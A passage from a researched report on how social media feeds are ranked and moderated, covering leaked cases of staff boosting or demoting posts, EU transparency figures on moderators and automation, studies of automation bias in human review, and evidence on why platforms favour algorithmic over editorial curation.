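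The memo is a draft, and the committee left much of its material out of the final report. Dean Jackson, one of its writers, later argued for fuller disclosure. The complete list was still not public when he returned to the subject in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). The secrecy also hurt research. Five social scientists complained in the journal *Science* that a study of Facebook's feed during the election had not accounted for these changes. The researchers who conducted the study stood by their results.

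Twitter was more open about a similar rule. On 7 November 2020 it announced that it would demote accounts that repeatedly spread election misinformation, and it demoted more than 2,500 in the first week. It told the committee that, by its own estimates, demoting labelled tweets and hashtags had reduced views of them by 40% in election week and by about 80% by mid-December.

Fourteen state attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024 after investigating it for more than two years. Confidential passages in the complaints were blacked out, but the redaction in Kentucky's was faulty. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) recounts that Kentucky Public Radio could read the hidden text by copying it and pasting it elsewhere. One passage describes an internal report that the main feed was showing too many people whom TikTok considered unattractive. The company then changed its algorithm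 to favour users it viewed as beautiful, according to Michigan Public (2024). The passage is the state's summary of TikTok's document, written to support the lawsuit.

### Single posts and accounts

Contractors once chose which topics appeared in Facebook's Trending list, a box of popular news topics beside the feed, and wrote the descriptions. In May 2016 some former contractors told reporters that colleagues had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook said it found no evidence of systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the contractors, who had also checked whether stories were true, and left the selection largely to software. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

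In January 2023 Forbes reported that TikTok staff promoted individual videos without telling viewers. In this practice, called "heating", employees pick a video and the system pushes it into users' feeds until it reaches a set number of views. The reporter, Emily Baker-White, spoke to six current and former employees of TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and obtained internal documents. One of these, the "MINT Heating Playbook", said heated videos made up 1% to 2% of all daily views, according to Search Engine Land. Some staff misused the tool, and one account gained more than 3 million views that way.

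TikTok confirmed the practice. In Fox 5 New York's *TikTok admits employees bypass algorithm to promote some videos*, a spokesperson said that the company promotes some videos to "diversify the content experience" and that only a few people, all in the United States, could approve this for American users. The company put the share of promoted videos at 0.002%, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*.

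That number is compatible with the playbook's much larger one because TikTok counted videos, while the playbook's figure counts views. If both figures describe the same period and region, which is uncertain, a heated video received between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video. A few people could determine one in every 50 or 100 views by approving a tiny number of videos.

The US Justice Department cited heating in July 2024, when it defended the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. It argued that China could use heating to spread propaganda, as the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024) reported. The public brief's wording on promoting videos to "achieve a certain number of video views", quoted by The Washington Times (2024), also appears in the playbook that Forbes obtained, so the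 passage adds little to the Forbes report about how heating works. It describes what China could do with the tool and does not show that China had done it. The department also asked to file a classified version of the brief, which TikTok would not see.

The quickest documented intervention boosted tweets by Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. On Sunday 12 February 2023, his tweet about the Super Bowl drew less engagement than President Biden's. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James, who worked at Twitter, asked engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform", according to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a Platformer newsletter report based on interviews and internal documents. Dozens of staff worked on the problem, and by Monday, Platformer reported, the system was multiplying the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000. The same factor would raise the soup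 recipe's score in the earlier example from 0.18 to 180, far above anything else in the feed.

Twitter did not announce a change, but users immediately noticed that their feeds were full of Musk's posts. He posted a meme about it and told people to wait while Twitter adjusted the "algorithm". According to the Washington Examiner (2023), engineers alleged that he had threatened to fire them if they failed. Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee", according to Fortune (2023). He also said that six months of data on his likes and views disproved it, and mentioned a brief bug.

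Nobody disputes that Musk's posts briefly flooded people's feeds, but accounts differ on whether he ordered it. Platformer reported that he did, based on documents and interviews, which makes that explanation more likely than a bug. Most later coverage repeats Platformer's reporting rather than independently confirming it. Platformer also reported that Twitter's adjustments that week reduced the boost to a factor below 1,000 but did not remove it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023).

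Staff told the House committee that under Twitter's earlier management, only Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, or Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer, could approve action against Donald Trump's account while he was president. Employees who tried to open the account in internal tools set off a security alert. These special arrangements for Trump limited moderation, unlike the reported boost for Musk, which promoted his account.

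### Who chose the records

Each of these cases became public because somebody wanted to expose a decision or needed evidence for a lawsuit. Haugen had worked on election misinformation and had filed at least eight complaints accusing Facebook of misleading investors, so her documents contain a lot about the 2020 election and anger in the feed. Gizmodo, which published some of the papers on ranking, called the view they offer "unfiltered, if fragmented".

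Lawyers have been the main source of new records since 2025, and they choose documents that support their claims. In August 2025 a North Carolina court unsealed a video in which current and former TikTok employees worry about how the algorithm affects teenagers (Duffy, *'You never want to leave'*, CNN, 2025). The *Tech Oversight Report*, published in January 2026 by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, summarises documents unsealed for trials over social media addiction and argues that Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok deliberately designed their products to addict young people. Both sets of exhibits concern the goals and design of the systems. The plaintiffs were trying to show that the products themselves are harmful, so they had little reason to look for cases in which an employee promoted a single post.

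The leaks show that an owner, a chief executive or an ordinary employee with the right tool could change what millions of people saw, sometimes within a day. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, or of whether it has become less common since 2023, because an employee who quietly promotes a charity appeal gives nobody a reason to leak it. TikTok's 1% to 2% is the only figure in these cases for the share of a service's views that came from hand-picked items, and it describes one company at one time. The nearest thing to a complete log is the list of 63 measures that Facebook gave the House committee, which covers a single election.

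## How many people review feeds, and what they catch

Staffing figures are the best evidence about ordinary days, since leaked records mostly describe unusual ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these figures from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these companies must report at least every six months on their moderation teams, the languages those teams cover and the error rates of automated moderation. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026.

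The reports give the number of moderators, who decide whether to remove a post or make it less visible, but not the number of people who decide how a feed ranks everything else.

### Moderators per million users

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU and 189 million users there in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. That is 19.8 moderators per million users, down from about 20.4 six months earlier. TikTok added 64 moderators over that period, but its number of users grew at a faster rate.

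The other companies count differently:

| Company | Moderators | What is known about automation |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3,738 for the EU (first half of 2026) | Software made 94.1% of removals with no human review |
| Meta | About 5,900 for the EU (2026) | Meta reports extensive automation |
| YouTube | Over 8,600 worldwide (June 2025) | Software first detected 98.8% of the items YouTube acted on |
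| X | 1,849 worldwide (an older count) | X marks nearly all its entries in an EU database as manual |

Meta's moderators work on both Facebook and Instagram, and some also review Spanish and Portuguese posts from outside the EU. Instagram alone had about 289 million EU users in late 2025, so Meta has at most 20 moderators per million users. The YouTube figure comes from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) and includes contractors and temporary staff. Together, they could watch about 7% of new uploads if they did nothing else. X had 1,849 moderators, or one for every 297,000 users worldwide, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*.

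Small languages have very few moderators. YouTube had 3,198 for English, 246 for German, six for Slovak, three for Irish and none for Maltese, counting anyone who reviewed at least ten videos in the language over six months. Another 6,908 handled material such as nudity, which can be judged without knowing the language. Some people appear in several of these counts. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* found similarly thin coverage of smaller languages across Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. On X, languages with no moderators account for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*.

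Software does not reliably make up for limited human review. On Google Maps, automated decisions about users' contributions were right 93% of the time in English, 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese.

### What "automated" means

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026. People decided about 6 million of those removals, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably look at many more videos and leave them up, but the removal figures don't show how many.

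The EU also keeps a public database in which platforms must record each restriction they impose and say whether software decided it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. X reported 20.9 million actions under its own rules but entered none of them in the database. The 218,000 records it did file concern illegal content. In nearly all of them, X stated that a person made the decision on the day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

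Google's label "non-automated detection" can also mislead, because it doesn't mean that anyone at Google looked at the item. Google's report lists 2.4 billion web addresses that Google Search removed in six months under this label. Almost all were copyright cases reported by rights holders, and Google says it automates the processing of some such notices, largely those from senders with a good record.

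These labels matter because people and software moderate differently. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated moderation tends to be faster and more uniform than manual moderation, which is more often specific to one country.

### Fewer reviewers at Meta and TikTok

Meta's count of EU moderators fell by 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. Meta had already outlined plans to replace moderators with AI systems, and Social Media Today suggests the cut could be part of those plans. TikTok's count of EU moderators has fallen by 41% since October 2024, when it was 6,354.

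Replacement by AI is a plausible explanation for both cuts, but the published figures don't show how many jobs software took over. The whole decline at TikTok came before 2026. Social Media Today reported that automation already accounted for 93.8% of removals in the second half of 2025, and that share has barely changed since.

Meta has also chosen to moderate less, which reduces the number of moderators it needs, however good its software is. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes "more targeted deployment of automated systems". The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025 because of changes in Meta's policies and approach.

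The effect of the cuts on the feeds is also unclear. In the first half of 2026, reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38%, while reports of hate speech on Facebook fell by about 19%. Either figure could reflect changes in what people posted, what they reported or what Meta looked for.

### People who judge samples

People also review rankings, but usually only in samples. Google employs thousands of outside "search quality raters", who score search results against written guidelines. They must give the lowest rating to pages that are harmful, misleading, untrustworthy or spammy. Google uses their scores, along with live tests, to measure whether its results are good enough, but the scores don't move any particular page up or down. Google's transparency report leaves out how many tests the company runs and how many ranking changes follow.

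According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, people review a test sample item by item before the company launches a new algorithm for detecting rule-breaking. YouTube draws a sample of views, asks reviewers which of the videos broke its rules, and estimates what share of all viewing went to such videos. The estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 0.14% to 0.15%, up from 0.10% to 0.12% the quarter before. These figures exclude spam, but they measure what the whole system missed, which a count of removals can't do.

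Samples catch common faults well but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects one view in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 views has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 30,000 views. A sample drawn from all of Europe could easily miss a fault that affects only Maltese speakers. The EDPS adds that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the software's output is uncertain.

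Moderation decisions sometimes affect ranking. Google Search demotes websites that receive many valid copyright notices, so decisions about single pages can together lower a whole site's ranking. Google and X also train their moderation software on moderators' past decisions, so one person's judgment of a video can affect thousands of similar videos that nobody reviews.

### What the software misses

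The new EU template asks companies how well their automated moderation performs. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right. Precision is the share of the items it acted on that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it acted on. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the second half of 2025:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
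|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose that all three figures describe the same set of items and that a share *p* of them broke the rules. Nearly all the errors are then rule-breaking items that the software left alone:

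1 − 0.9892 ≈ *p* × (1 − 0.0015), so *p* ≈ 1.1%

A program that never acted on anything would also be right about 98.9% of the time. Google says that software finds most such videos and that moderators may then confirm the decision. The very low recall could therefore mean that the software rarely acts alone, rather than that YouTube leaves nearly all of them up.

TikTok reports much higher recall, but the figure is identical to the share of violating content that TikTok says its software handled automatically in the same six months. This suggests that TikTok divided automated removals by all removals. If so, a harmful video that neither software nor a moderator detected would not count as a miss.

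Appeals reveal some of the opposite mistakes, where a company restricted something it shouldn't have. On Google Shopping, owners in the EU appealed against fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, but Google reversed its decision in 71% of the cases it closed. The real error rate could be anywhere between these two figures, because people with weak grounds rarely appeal and many with strong grounds don't either.

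Users can also take disputes to outside bodies, which overturned 52% of the platform decisions they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. In the first half of 2025, these bodies decided 12 YouTube cases on the merits, all against the company. Google reports that it implemented none of those decisions.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. It would weaken any review process where software flags a post and a person confirms the decision.

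People ought to agree with a system that is usually right, so high rates of agreement, though often offered as evidence of automation bias, are not enough to detect it. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* notes that users of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the system is wrong. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect, even among experienced radiologists.

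*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people improve an algorithm's output when they are free to change it. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each listing nine facts such as a student's favourite subject and family background, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

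Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so any preference had to come from how the source was labeled. They randomly selected 108 participants who had to submit the estimate unchanged. The other 184 could adjust it, although 40% of the time they received estimates from the source they had not chosen. Participants did not learn during the experiment how accurate the predictions were.

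Participants who could not adjust the estimates chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

Simple rubber-stamping doesn't explain the result, because participants changed 63% of the estimates. They changed the wrong ones. When an estimate was at least 26 percentiles off, they adjusted it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors, and they moved it less. They were equally likely to adjust human and algorithmic estimates, but made smaller changes to the algorithm's. (The authors' own summary, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, says that people were less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates, which the paper's figures don't support.)

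Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake. This is fair, but it makes them sound more careless than they were. An estimate was badly wrong when a student had done far better or worse than her profile suggested, and participants had only that profile, which the model had already used. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer with no extra information adds noise, but weaker evidence about a reviewer who has information the software lacks. The loss of accuracy was also small, at about 3%. The rise in confidence may matter more in practice, since a company could win users' trust by adding reviewers who don't improve the results.

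### When reviewers' mistakes spread

Reviewers' mistakes could do more damage in a recommender system, because the system learns from them. In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue that human checks can contribute to a "cascade", in which several trivial faults build into a serious one. People who oversee recommender systems often work upstream, judging the quality of data or search results. If they judge wrongly, the system learns a poor association. Its recommendations still look reasonable at first, so nobody steps in, and users' responses to them become the next round of training data.

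In the earlier example, a tired moderator might label a sarcastic complaint about parking charges as harassment. Software trained on that label starts to demote similar complaints. Fewer readers see them and reply, so the ranking model learns to predict few replies to complaints.

This short position paper has no new data, and its evidence is mixed. Its main figure, that overseers are right only about half the time, comes from a European Commission study of hiring and lending. In that study, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. The paper's clearest social media example is that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so it flagged far more Arabic posts. The disparity resulted from Meta's decision about where to spend money, not from the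 moderators who reviewed those posts.

The argument also depends on what kind of mistakes reviewers make. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but automation bias produces errors in the same direction, which don't. If moderators tend to confirm whatever the software flags, training the software on their confirmations reinforces its mistakes. X says it also trains on randomly chosen posts, which should limit this effect if the people labelling those posts don't see the software's classification first.

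### When oversight helps

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers false or unsafe, most of them with a case in which they failed:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | A Tesla on Autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
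| Automation doesn't sway the reviewer | Radiologists did worse when the AI was wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice | Police in Durham often followed a reoffending score |
| Reviewers have the authority to overrule | Advisers on England's 2020 exam algorithm could not change its use |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automatic controls |
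| Reviewers have the tools to intervene | Polish job advisers were overworked, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Doctors chose worse treatments when bad advice came with a simple explanation |
| Reviewers will make up for a weak system | Oncologists lacked time to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe advice |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a risk tool |
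| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television before a fatal crash |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian officials had targets for issuing debt notices quickly |

None of these cases involves a feed, but several of the same problems occur in content moderation. The EDPS describes moderators at outside contractors who have seconds to judge each flagged item and often get no counselling after viewing violence or child abuse. Before the 2020 election, Facebook's staff had the tools to demote harmful posts, but Zuckerberg limited how strongly they could use them.

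The EDPS gives four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also recommends enough time for each decision and training that includes examples of the system failing. Research has found that such training reduces automation bias.

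Some of its other suggestions would suit moderation teams. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the software's. Two people can judge the same item separately. Airport scanners insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, then tell them at once whether they caught them. A platform could do the same with posts whose correct label it already knows, and would learn how often its moderators mislabel them.

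The laboratory findings apply most directly to moderators who confirm or reject what software has flagged, because the task is similar. Moderators may do better than the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, since they can know a dialect or a local dispute that the software misreads. Google says its algorithms can't always tell terrorist propaganda from footage that documents human rights abuses. But moderators also work for months on distressing material, which no short experiment reproduces. They can also correct only what reaches them, and a harmful post that Facebook's software misses may never reach them unless a user reports it.

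The experiments are a much weaker guide for ranking. Sele and Chugunova could measure every error because they could check each answer against a student's actual test result. Two careful raters may disagree about whether the soup recipe belongs above the parking complaint, and no fact settles which of them is right. Kennedy and colleagues describe research on human oversight of recommender systems as "growing but not yet mature".

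Reviewers who examine a sample before a ranking change goes live can meet the EDPS's conditions more easily than anyone watching live feeds. These reviewers have time, and the company can give them the information they need. Their authority depends on whether the company will hold back a change that raises engagement if they object to its effect on the feed.

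## Measurements of why automation pays

A large service could afford to have a person look at every post once. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each post, she checks 2,880 in an eight-hour day. A service whose users publish 500 million posts a day would then need about 174,000 reviewers on duty, or 243,000 staff if each works five days a week. At an assumed $30,000 a year each, they would cost $7.3 billion a year. Meta's revenue was $60.8 billion in three months, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), so the reviewers would cost it about 3% of its annual revenue at that rate.

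None of these people would have ranked anyone's feed. At the same speed, ranking just 100 posts a day for each of Instagram's 2 billion daily users would take 69 million reviewers.

People can sort smaller collections by hand. An editor could spend ten seconds on each of the 80 or so articles on a news site's homepage and finish in under 15 minutes. At the same pace, one person could get through all 7,000 titles on Netflix in the United States in two and a half working days. Instagram is too large to sort this way, but a newspaper or a film service has a reason to use an algorithm only if choosing separately for each person brings in more clicks or viewing than one good list for everybody.

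### Editors against an algorithm

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, compared editors' and an algorithm's choice of articles on the homepage of one of Germany's largest news sites, which had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its revenue from advertising. From December 2017 to May 2018, software randomly assigned each homepage visit to one of two versions. In one, every reader saw all the articles in the same order, set by editors. In the other, the editors' top three articles stayed in place and an algorithm filled the fourth slot with another article from the page, typically one the editors had placed ten slots lower.

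The algorithm used a method from Google News. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on stories in each of several hundred narrow categories, then picked an article from the most promising category. For a new reader, it relied on what other people were clicking on at the time, then gave more weight to her own clicks as they accumulated.

In a comparison of different visits by the same reader, the fourth slot got about 3.75% more clicks when the algorithm filled it than when editors did. An average visit produced only 0.027 clicks on that slot, so the gain was about one click per thousand visits. Across all visits, however, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks under the algorithm. The results differ at least partly because many people visited only once, and the same-reader comparison can't use their visits. The comparison of all visits is more relevant to a site deciding whether to let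 the algorithm fill the slot on every visit, and it slightly favours the editors.

The algorithm's advantage depended on how much data it had on the reader. With up to three earlier visits to learn from, it did worse than the editors. It started to do better than them at about five visits. At 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than they did, and further visits added little.

A coding error showed that the data also had to be fresh. A programmer had written the year 2017 into the code, so from 1 to 6 January 2018 the algorithm received no new information about individual readers. Clicks on its choices fell to 11% below those on the editors' choices, and the gap widened each day the error went unnoticed. The error affected readers with a longer history less.

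Editors also did better on days with surprising news, because past clicks are a poor guide to interest in a story nobody expected. During the talks to form a German government in early 2018, and when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics, the algorithm's slot drew fewer clicks on politics and sport than the editors' slot did. The algorithm's benefit was also smaller across all days with unusually high interest in some subject, which made up about a fifth of the total.

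For readers with typical tastes, the algorithm matched the editors even before it had any data about those readers. For readers with unusual tastes, it started well behind the editors but improved more as those readers returned.

Claussen and colleagues tested whether readers simply like the idea of a personal recommendation. In an online survey, they showed 1,413 people randomly chosen articles, some labeled "Recommended for you" and some with a label crediting the editor. Neither label changed how often people clicked, which suggests that the gain on the real site came from the choice of article.

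The financial case is less convincing. The researchers estimate that automating the whole homepage would earn the site an extra $18,270 a month from advertising, compared with about $7,200 a month for a data scientist. But they assume that the 3.75% gain would apply to every slot, and the fourth slot receives only about 3% of the site's clicks. At the prices they use, the gain measured in that slot is worth about $550 a month, leaving aside any effect on other articles. Their estimate also uses the comparison within readers. With the plain comparison, the profit would become a loss.

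The experiment judged both the editors and the algorithm by clicks, which the algorithm was built to maximise. Claussen and colleagues argue that editors at an advertising-funded site also want clicks, and they show that the subjects editors favour on the homepage are the ones people click on most. That argument is reasonable for the average story, but an editor who puts a pension reform in fourth place because readers ought to know about it would do worse on this measure even though she was doing her job.

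### What personalisation adds at Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations by simpler methods. They did this with a model of viewers' choices, which they fitted to the records of two million users in the United States. On each day in the model, a user either watches one title or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it suits her viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers then swapped in other recommendations and recalculated what people would choose:

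| Method replacing the current one | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's approach about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorisation matches users to titles by lists of numbers, as the two-tower design does, but without neural networks.

A single list of popular titles would therefore keep 88% of engagement. Personalisation accounts for the other 12%, and the older method could already provide two-thirds of that. Even random recommendations do better than one might expect, partly because people can search for a title or resume a series from the "continue watching" row, which the researchers left unchanged.

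They also asked why people are much more likely to watch what Netflix recommends to them, comparing users who were recommended a title with an average user who was not. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the first group already liked that kind of title more. Another 42% came from targeting, in which Netflix picked people on whom the recommendation would have an unusually large effect. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation has on anyone. Moderately popular titles gained the most from targeting because they appeal to a large but specific group of people.

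These model estimates depend on the assumption that differences in what Netflix showed people are random after accounting for the information its recommender system uses. The researchers tested the model against a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some users more or fewer titles of certain kinds. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. This is good support for the model's account of how viewers switch between titles, but weaker support for the 12% estimate, because the experiment did not move anyone to a list of popular titles.

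Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. They say engagement and variety are good proxies for what personalisation is worth to the company, because both are associated with customers staying longer. They decline to say precisely what it is worth to users. They also did not compare the system with human editors, who might do better than a popularity chart.

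### Meta's figures on time spent

The most recent figures are Meta's own measurements of its services, which it reports to investors. The third-quarter figures here are from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the October earnings call.

| What Meta measured in 2026 | Increase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Instagram, second quarter | At least 10% | A year earlier |
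| Time watching video on Facebook, second quarter | 9% | A year earlier |
| Time per user on Threads, third quarter | Over 20% | A year earlier |
| Time watching Reels on Instagram | Over 4% | One improvement to relevance |
| Time watching Reels on Facebook | 1% | A new way of finding candidates |
| Sessions on Instagram | 0.15% | One release of a new ranking model |

The comparisons with a year earlier are poor evidence of how much ranking contributed to growth. Meta credits much of the growth to better recommendations, but it also made other changes during the year, and people's habits may have changed for unrelated reasons. The same problem applies to earlier claims, such as the 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and the 10% rise on Threads in PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, which covers the third quarter of 2025.

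The results for single changes are more informative if they come from the randomised tests that Meta normally runs before a launch, but the company did not describe the tests on either call. It also had a strong incentive to tell investors about successful changes, so these figures don't show what a typical change achieves.

Meta called the release that raised Instagram sessions by 0.15% its largest single ranking improvement to date on Reels. With 2 billion people opening Instagram daily, that increase means at least 3 million more sessions a day.

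### What keeps automation in place

Human review costs money for every post, whereas most of the cost of ranking software comes before the first post, and each additional post adds very little. Meta says that a language model now analyses every public Reels and feed post on Instagram for qualities such as topic and tone. It would take a quarter of a million people to look at each of these posts once. Meta spent $31.1 billion on servers, data centres and other capital in the second quarter of 2026, though that pays for much more than ranking.

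High fixed costs favour large operators. A change that raised Meta's advertising revenue by 0.1% would bring in about $59 million a quarter. At the German news site, a gain of 3.75% across the whole homepage would bring in about $55,000. Meta can therefore justify teams of engineers working on improvements far too small to be worth a newspaper's effort.

Data also favours services that already have regular users, though less than people often suppose. In the German experiment, most of the benefit arrived within 50 visits and old data lost value within days, so a new rival could catch up fairly quickly if it could attract the visits. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research examines algorithms vs editors*, Sen similarly says that data gives a news organisation some advantage but doesn't seem to bring dominance. The benefit also varies between users. De Pasquale and colleagues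 describe a loop in which people whose preferences a system predicts poorly get worse recommendations, engage less and so provide less data for improving them.

Operators also test changes constantly and usually judge them by engagement. A hundred changes that each add 0.1% would together add 10.5% if the gains multiplied, but in practice some overlap or fade. Click tests give results within days, while any loss of trust may take years to appear and is hard to trace to one change. A proposal to give a slot back to editors would have to pass the same engagement test, and for regular readers of the German site it would fail by a wide margin. Zuckerberg set a similar condition in 2020 when Facebook staff asked him to weaken downstream MSI.

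A company that gives up engagement ranking while its competitors keep it is at a disadvantage. Field experiments have found that people spend less time on a service when it shows them posts in chronological order, and some of that time may go to competitors. If every service gave up engagement ranking at once, users could not switch to a more engaging feed, but no single company can arrange that.

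How many users a company would lose also depends on what their friends do. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), people said they would value other social apps substantially more if a ban made everyone leave TikTok than if they alone left. A service that made its feed less engaging might therefore lose few people at first, because their friends would still be there, and then lose many once enough friends had gone, though this extrapolates from an experiment about a ban. None of these studies covers a large social network that gave up ranking while its competitors kept it, so the evidence on losing users to rivals is thinner than the evidence on costs or testing.

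### Does use show that people want it?

All four mechanisms would keep automated feeds in place whether or not people were glad to have them. The usual reply is that using a social network is voluntary. If people come back every day when they could stop, economists would normally infer that the service makes them better off.

That inference fails when other people's use makes it unpleasant to stay away. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with TikTok and Instagram. A student may dislike Instagram and still use it because everyone else at her university makes plans there. The amount she would accept to give it up alone therefore reflects her fear of being left out as well as her enjoyment. To separate the two, the researchers also asked students how much they would accept, or pay, for everyone to give it up together.

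More than 1,000 American college students took part. The researchers asked each one to name a price for deactivating an account for four weeks, then drew an offer at random and paid those whose price it met. Under this procedure a student does best by naming her true price. The average answers of current users, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) give them in *Product market traps in social media*, were:

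| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while others at her university also get offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all participants at her university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, the average user gains a lot from TikTok and Instagram, and about 90% of users gain something. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have the app taken away from everyone, including themselves. Students who didn't use the apps wanted this even more. Among people who wanted an app gone but kept using it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

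The researchers ran the same test on map apps to see whether students simply disliked technology companies or time spent on phones. They found no trap, and only 5% of participants said they would prefer a world without the apps.

There are reasons for caution about the exact amounts. College students depend on their classmates' social plans more than most people do. The joint deactivation was to go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%, according to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper. Some may have answered as if the question were hypothetical, although those who thought the deactivation more likely gave more negative values. The share of unhappy users also depends on the question asked. While 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove it from campus, 33% said they would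 prefer to live in a world without it. On Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay to remove it from campus.

Even the lowest of these shares is too large to treat daily use as proof that people are glad a service exists. But the experiment covered whole apps. Students couldn't choose to keep Instagram and switch off its ranking, so the results don't show how many objected to the algorithm. This kind of trap can also arise without an algorithm. In a survey from the 2023 paper, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would rather live in a world without those brands.

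Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their results strengthen the case for restricting design features that make people more afraid of being left out. Ranking could be such a feature if, for example, it puts friends' parties at the top of the feed, but the experiment did not test this.

The argument applies much less to Netflix. A subscriber's enjoyment of a film depends little on whether her friends subscribe, and she pays every month for the service. Her continued use is therefore better evidence that she values it, though it doesn't show how much of that value comes from the recommendations rather than the films.

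### Why some services keep editors

Editors at the German site always chose the homepage's 80 articles and its top three places, and the algorithm could only move one of their selections up. A mistake by the algorithm could put a dull story in fourth place, but editors had vetted every story it could choose.

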